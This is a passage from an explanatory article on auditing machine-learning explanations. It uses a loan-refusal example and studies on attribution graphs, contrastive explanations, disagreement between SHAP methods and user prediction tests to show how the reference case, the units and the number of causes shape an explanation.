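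But replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer as expected from the labels, whatever those features represent. That is difficult to explain if "Texas" is only a label in the researchers' minds. The test supports the group's role in this prompt but doesn't establish exactly which features belong in the group, and another researcher might leave out a few and get the same result. So the criticism applies more to the names and boundaries of the groups than to the claim that the model uses an intermediate step.

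Pafla and colleagues also propose judging units by a different standard, whether people can change one and rely on a definite effect. They imagine a clinic that scores chest-pain patients with a short formula like the lender's. A high blood test result raises one patient's score from 1.5 to 2.5, above the threshold of 2 for seeing a specialist the same day, and the staff can see exactly why the decision changed. A chatbot could cite the same facts without any guarantee that changing one would have a predictable effect.

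Their argument rests on imagined scenes like this one, not on an experiment, but the standard is sensible for the people who use a model. By that standard, a group of features can be a good unit for a developer, who can switch it off and see what happens, but it is a poor unit for a nurse, who has no way to do that.

Researchers have also begun to automate the grouping. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, presented in 2026, gives descriptions of the features to a language model, which sorts them into groups. By automatic measures, the model's groups were as interpretable as human-made groups. In 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, the model found a group for the intermediate step, like Texas in the earlier example.

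This saves labour but doesn't fully answer the criticism. The language model works from written descriptions and has presumably learned that Dallas is in Texas, so it may form a Texas group because of that association. It can't invent features, but it could group some that play no common part in the computation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* notes that researchers often don't check automatic labels by intervening on the network. Its method uses fixed rules to group features by how they respond to a few short prompts about chosen concepts. The rules make the grouping easier to inspect, but somebody still has to choose the concepts.

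### Fitting the units to the reader's expertise

If no set of units is right for everyone, the explainer needs a way to judge which ones a reader can use. Research on planning programs offers one. In *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) treat a person's understanding of a task as the program's own model with some details missing.

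In one example, a rover on Mars has to collect a rock sample. Its model lists the conditions for each action. The rover can take a sample only if it is at the right place, has an empty store and has more than 75% battery. To model someone who knows nothing about batteries, the program deletes every mention of the battery level. The simplified model allows everything the full one does and more, so a person who has it in mind may suggest plans that can't work.

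The rover plans to visit the lander, recharge there and then collect a rock sample. A mission operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. An engineer asks why it doesn't go straight there and recharge from its solar cells on the way. Each question contains a foil, the alternative plan the person has in mind, and the foil shows what that person knows. People rarely suggest a plan they know is impossible, so the operator is probably not thinking about energy, while the engineer already is.

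The program arranges the possible simplified models by which details they leave out. With the five details in this example, there could be up to 32 models. The program uses the person's foil to estimate which models they might have in mind, then looks for a small number of missing details that would show them why the foil fails. The operator needs to hear that sampling requires a charged battery and that the rover recharges at the lander. The engineer already knows this but needs to hear what is wrong with the solar plan, perhaps that the panels aren't active. Finding the best explanation can take too long, so the program may use a good approximation.

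Trying to change an explanation's level of detail can easily change its subject. In another example from Sreedharan and colleagues, the rover might tell an operator that it has to drop off samples at the base, or tell an engineer that its motors need recalibrating every 20 miles. They present these as explanations for different levels of expertise, but the two explanations give separate causes rather than the same cause in more or less detail. If both are true, the operator may also want to know about the motors, in simpler words.

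There is some evidence that people explain plans by choosing which details to keep. Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, asked 20 people to explain why one plan was worse than another. In one task, a driver delivers meat and cereal. A refrigerated truck can visit the grocer first and needs 25 minutes of driving. An unrefrigerated one has to visit the butcher first, because the meat spoils after 21 minutes, and needs 35. If we delete the rule about spoiling from both problems, both trucks can take the shorter route and the difference disappears, so the rule explains the difference. The researchers score such a deletion as follows:

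convergence = 1 − (difference after the deletion / difference before it)

Here the score is 1 − 0/10 = 1. Another check is whether the deletion changes the quality of the original plan. Without it, deleting all the deliveries would count as an excellent explanation, since two drivers with nothing to deliver are equally fast.

Of the 160 explanations people gave, 151 cited at least one detail that the researchers could delete in this way. Almost any reason that mentions a rule of the task would count, so this figure is less informative than the effects of deleting the details. For 60% of the 265 cited details, deletion removed the difference completely, and in about 80% of those cases it left the quality of the original plan unchanged. People mostly picked details that mattered, without describing the task so coarsely that the original plan no longer made sense.

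The participants included engineers, a carer and a therapist, and Krarup and colleagues saw no notable difference between their explanations. The study doesn't rule out an effect of expertise, because the sample was small, everyone read the same plain description of each task, and the participants wrote explanations instead of receiving them.

A lender could infer an applicant's level of abstraction from her foil. If she asks, "Would you have approved me if I had paid off my cards?", she is treating her cards as a separate item, and an answer about her debt in general would not answer her question. The lender can tell her that paying off the 5,000 on her cards would have raised her score from 29 to 44, still 16 points short, and then add that the car loan and the study loan count at the same rate.

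## Testing whether the choices fit the question and the reader

The lender could send the applicant several letters, all of them true, and some would help her much more than others. An auditor judging one of these letters can check which question it answers, how far it depends on the lender's settings, whether the model behaves as the letter implies, and what readers learn from it. The first check takes a few minutes and the last requires a group of readers, so it makes sense to do them in that order.

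### Write down the question

Suppose the lender writes that the applicant's income lowered her score by 20 points and her time in the job lowered it by 10. The auditor should work out which question this answers, stating it with a fact and a foil. The figures come from comparing her with the average applicant, so the question is "Why did she score 29 rather than 59?" But she had asked why the lender refused her and approved her friend. Her friend earns less than she does, so her income can't be the answer, even if the 20-point figure is accurate.

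If the auditor can't tell from the letter what the foil is, the lender has to supply it. The auditor should also run the model on the reference case. Here, that would show that the lender would refuse the average applicant too.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains six explanations of an imaginary loan refusal that make good exercises for this check. One lists all the facts about the applicant. Another states that she would have got the loan with a job and an income above $40,000. A third compares her with a customer whom the bank approved, and a fourth with herself two years earlier, when she got a loan. The remaining two compare her with the most similar customer whom the bank also refused. These may help to show that the bank treats similar people alike, but they can't explain why it refused her rather than approving her, because both people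 got the same result.

### Change the settings

Next, the auditor can change the reference case, the units and the number of causes. The conclusion should stay the same if the question does. But a new reference case may change the question, so a different answer isn't always a bad sign.

Suppose the lender claims that debt was the main reason the applicant fell short of people it only just approved. The auditor tries three changes. In one, the auditor widens the group to everyone who scored from 60 to 75. On average, people in this wider group have an income of 34, a debt of 5 and three years in the job.

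| Change | Largest contribution | Is it still the same question? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Debt, −18 | |
| Widen the group of people just approved | Debt, −21 | Nearly |
| Compare her with the average applicant | Income, −20 | No |
| List her three debts separately | Time in job, −10 | Yes |

The result for the average applicant doesn't count against the lender's claim, since it concerns a different question. The result for separate debts does, because only the way the lender records the debts has changed. The lender could address this by writing "your debts taken together". It could also make the weaker claim that her debts and her time in the job both lowered her score, which is true for either group of approved people and whether the debts are listed together or separately.

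The auditor can vary the number of causes by replacing the applicant's figures, one at a time, with the averages for people who were narrowly approved, until the decision changes. In her case, the decision changes only after all three figures are replaced, so a letter with two reasons would leave out one that she needs.

Claims about a network's internals need a similar check. Several circuits or algorithms may fit the same network equally well, so the auditor can check whether a claim holds for all of them.

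An explainer with an interest in the outcome can pick a flattering comparison, and disclosing the choice lets other people check it.

### When two methods disagree

Auditors may also have to compare explanations that different methods produce for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about this. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the results disagreed. Nearly all thought the sizes of feature contributions were not comparable between methods. They cared more about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

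Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top few features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require each shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two apply to any features the user chooses. One is the correlation between the two rankings, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

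The measures can give very different results for the same two explanations. When the applicant is compared with people just approved, the largest contributions come from debt, then time in the job, then income. Comparing the applicant with the average applicant reverses this order. Both explanations put time in the job second, with a negative sign, so all four measures of the top two features give ½. But the rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible, and the two explanations order every pair of features differently. Both explanations are exactly right about the formula, so even the lowest agreement score doesn't show that either is wrong.

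Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. On the criminal records, the methods agreed less about rank as the lists of top features grew longer. They agreed even less on the loan data, which has more features. On the news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

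On the photographs, two methods that divided a picture into regions agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two that used single pixels showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001. The difference in units may explain part of that gap, but the two pairs also used different methods.

Some of the methods formed two pairs, with strong agreement within each pair and strong disagreement between them. The first pair was a method that measures how fast the output changes with each feature, and a smoothed version of that method. The second was integrated gradients and a method that multiplies that rate of change by the feature's value. This split fits the later findings of Higgs and colleagues, since the first pair measures sensitivity and the second compares the input with a reference case.

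Practitioners often had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of such explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This might make the methods easier to use together, but agreement is not evidence that they answer the right question. Two methods that both use a reference case of zeros will agree about the loan applicant without explaining why she was refused.

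### When one method disagrees with itself

An explanation can also change even when the question, the model and the method stay the same. Software that estimates Shapley values often fills in absent features with values from a random sample of reference cases. Suppose the lender's software draws ten applicants each time. In one run, their average income is 40, their average debt is 12 and their average time in the job is three years, so the applicant's income contributes −20 and her time in the job −10. In the next run, the averages are 34, 12 and four years, and the contributions are −8 and −15. Her main weakness appears to change from income to time in the job because the software drew different applicants.

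Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, call this variation explanation multiplicity. They ran SHAP five times on each case, drawing a new sample of 100 reference cases each time, and compared every pair of runs. For a neural network trained on 45,000 loan records, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs. Choosing more representative samples reduced this only to 32.0%. Some of the variation may come from other random steps in the software, which the researchers could not fully control.

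The problem was much smaller on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records each. On those, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96% to 97% of runs, compared with 70.2% on the loan records. An auditor can't tell in advance how large the problem will be. A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. For several kinds of model trained on the loan records, explanations sometimes varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

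The result also depends on how the auditor compares the runs. Hwang and colleagues built benchmarks from randomly generated explanations. When they measured only how far the contributions moved, practically no pair of runs differed by more than the benchmark. When they compared the top three features, up to 49% of pairs did. People mostly read the order of the features, and a small change in either of two similar contributions can reverse that order.

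Software can reduce the variation by grouping the data into clusters and using the centre of each cluster as a reference case. Repeated runs then agree much better, but changing the reference cases also slightly changes the question being answered. On the loan records, the top three in between 78% and 90% of explanations made this way differed from the result with all the data by more than the benchmark.

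The auditor can check whether the methods disagree because of noise or because they address different questions by running each method several times with everything else fixed. If one method's runs disagree, the lender should use a larger sample or report how often each feature came first. If each method is stable but the methods disagree, they probably differ in their reference cases, rules for filling in absent features, or units. The auditor should test the model that made the decision, not a retrained copy. On the smaller datasets, retraining generally changed explanations more than drawing a new sample did.

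Reruns take a lot of computing time for a whole dataset but little for one letter. In one test by Hwang and colleagues, a single run on 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about ten seconds per case.

### Intervene on the causes named

A claim about what caused a model's output implies a prediction about what the model would do if those causes changed. The auditor should write down the prediction before running the model, preferably as a number. If debt lowered the applicant's score by 18 points compared with people just approved, giving her their average debt of 6 should raise her score from 29 to 47. The auditor should also try a change that ought to make no difference. If the lender claims to use only income, debt and time in the job, a new postcode should leave her score at 29.

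An explanation may not support the prediction a reader expects. For the woman the removal firm rejected, sex and lifting ability each have a Shapley value of −½. These values imply only that changing both features would raise the output by 1, not that changing either alone would get her hired, so the auditor should test both changes together.

Researchers often combine many interventions in a deletion test. They remove features in the order of importance that an explanation gives them, for instance by substituting reference values, and measure how quickly the output changes. Here is such a test for the applicant, with values from people just approved:

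| Order of replacement | Her score after each step | Share of the 32 points regained | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, time in job, income | 47, 57, 61 | 56%, 88%, 100% | 81% |
| Income, time in job, debt | 33, 43, 61 | 13%, 44%, 100% | 52% |

Starting with debt regains the points sooner, which supports an explanation that puts debt first. But the test also depends on a reference case. With the average applicant's values, the scores are 29, 39 and 59 when debt comes first, and 49, 59 and 59 when income comes first, which supports the explanation that puts income first. A correct explanation can therefore fail a deletion test that uses a different reference case than the explanation does.

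*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value on two tests. The deletion test measured how quickly the model became uncertain as features were removed, and the insertion test put the features back. The kind that uses zeros as its reference did best on deletion, and one that uses only reference cases with a chosen output did best on insertion. Readers found explanations of these two kinds less clear than most of the others, so success on such tests does not indicate whether readers will understand an explanation.

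### Ask readers to predict the model

An explanation can be accurate and still give its reader a wrong idea of the model. The auditor can test for this by showing people the explanation and asking them to predict what the model would do with inputs they haven't seen.

The inputs should suit the reader's purpose. The applicant needs questions about altered versions of her own file. For example, someone told only that an income of 45.5 was enough might wrongly predict that she would get the loan after moving to a new job at that salary. A loan officer, who handles many applicants, also needs questions about other people's files.

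Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, ran a test of this kind with 40 people on video calls and 107 online. The participants imagined lending money through a website where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts. They saw tables of 16 loan requests, shaded red and blue to show the Shapley values. They could also load more requests, or invent one and see the model's prediction for it.

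The test had eight questions. Six asked for a prediction from five ranges of risk, and two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers on average. The people on calls averaged 2.85 and the online group averaged 2.66. Both groups did better than guessing but answered only about a third of the questions correctly.

Participants also rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage:

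| Stage | Video calls | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings at first, but the group's final ratings were lower than those it gave before seeing any explanations. Among the people on calls, 63% gave a lower final rating than they had after exploring the explanations, as did 72% of those online.

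Nobody in the study took the test without seeing explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations improved people's predictions. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing a second group that sees the model's outputs but no explanations. The online group's ratings did not clearly fall until people saw their results, so the drop may partly reflect disappointment with a low mark.

### Why people's own ratings are not enough

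Chromik and colleagues were looking for the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well we understand how things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported it in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people in their research first rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

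People may make this mistake partly because they confuse two levels of description. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for instructions or for an account of how the parts interact. Someone who can operate a device may therefore feel they understand its mechanism. The loan applicant might know that paying off debt would raise her score without knowing how the model combines debt with her other figures. Knowing this may be enough for her, but an auditor needs to know more.

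Asking readers to write out an explanation can make them more cautious, but it is a crude test of the explanation they read. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also makes people realize they understand less than they thought. A drop in a reader's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a particular explanation misled them. A reader's wrong prediction about the model is more informative because the auditor can see which case the reader got wrong.

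Ratings of how easy an explanation is can be misleading too. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found an explanation easiest when they understood the information it gave but did badly on what it left unspecified. A good test therefore includes some questions that can't be answered from the explanation, with "can't tell" as an option. A reader of the applicant's letter should choose "can't tell" when asked whether the lender treats income the same way for everyone.

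The readers in a test should also resemble the people who will use the explanation. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports evidence that AI novices benefit less from explanations than experts do but are more likely to feel satisfied with them without good reason. Approval from the lender's data scientists would not show that applicants understand its letters.

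Preferences can't replace a test either. Ahn and colleagues analyzed responses from 698 people, who each ranked the six kinds of explanation for one imaginary decision, such as a loan refusal or a film recommendation. Overall, contrastive explanations were neither the most popular nor the easiest to understand, which is a reason not to assume everybody likes them. But the participants didn't have to predict anything, so their rankings don't show which explanation would have taught them most.

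### More confidence without better decisions

When an explanation is meant to help people make decisions, the auditor should measure those decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. In each review, the person decided whether a case was risky and reported their confidence. Some reviews had no explanation. The rest had a chart of one of the eight kinds of Shapley value, along with reasons in words, always in the same layout.

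The table gives the results as odds ratios. A confidence figure of 1.5, for example, means the odds of reporting higher confidence were 50% higher than without an explanation. Reviews without an explanation are also the baseline for accuracy, but the baseline for clarity is the average for all the explanations.

| How absent features get their values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
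| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average case | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Independent filling-in | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional filling-in | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Only cases with a chosen output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the explanations reliably improved accuracy, but the average case, conditional filling-in and counterfactual cases clearly raised analysts' confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a machine too readily. The results don't show that analysts followed wrong advice more often, but a manager who judged the explanations by how confident the analysts felt would have overestimated their value.

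The abstract's claim that explanations consistently increased confidence is overstated, because random values had almost no effect on confidence. The accuracy figures are also imprecise. The highest, 1.19, has a standard error of 0.23, so the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss.

The audit also tested whether automatic scores predict what people think of an explanation. None of the standard scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence. For example, using zeros gave the best deletion score but the worst clarity. Confidence was lower when explanations concentrated the credit on a few features, which is another reason not to assume that shorter explanations are better.

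An explanation should also help people more than simpler information does. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations did not significantly improve people's performance over showing only the model's confidence. Explanations that used rules or examples often made people rely more on the model, even when it was wrong. A fair test therefore includes some wrong predictions and a group that sees only the model's confidence.

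### From symptom to cause

When an explanation fails one of these checks, the failure usually points to a particular choice, although other causes are possible.

| Symptom | Choice that probably caused it | Check that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true, but the person still asks why | The foil | Write out "why this rather than that?" for the question asked and the question answered |
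| The reference case gets the same decision as the person | The reference case | Run the model on the reference case |
| A feature gets no credit, but changing it changes the output | A reference case with the same value for that feature | Change the reference and recompute |
| A feature gets credit, but the model never uses it | Conditional filling-in | Change only that feature and run the model |
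| Two methods disagree, and each gives the same answer every time | Different references, filling-in rules or units | Run both with the same settings |
| The main reason changes from run to run | Too small a sample of reference cases | Repeat with new samples, then with a larger one |
| Someone fixes every reason in the letter and gets the same decision | Too few causes | Change all the named causes together in the model |
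| A group of related items matters, but none of them ranks near the top | Units that are too fine | Group the items and recompute |
| A description of a network fits an untrained copy equally well | Too flexible a mapping between levels of abstraction | Repeat the test with random weights |
| Readers can predict changes to one case but not the results for new cases | A local explanation used as a global one | Test readers on other people's files |
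| Readers feel sure but predict badly | A level of detail that doesn't suit their task | Compare their predictions with those of people who saw no explanation |
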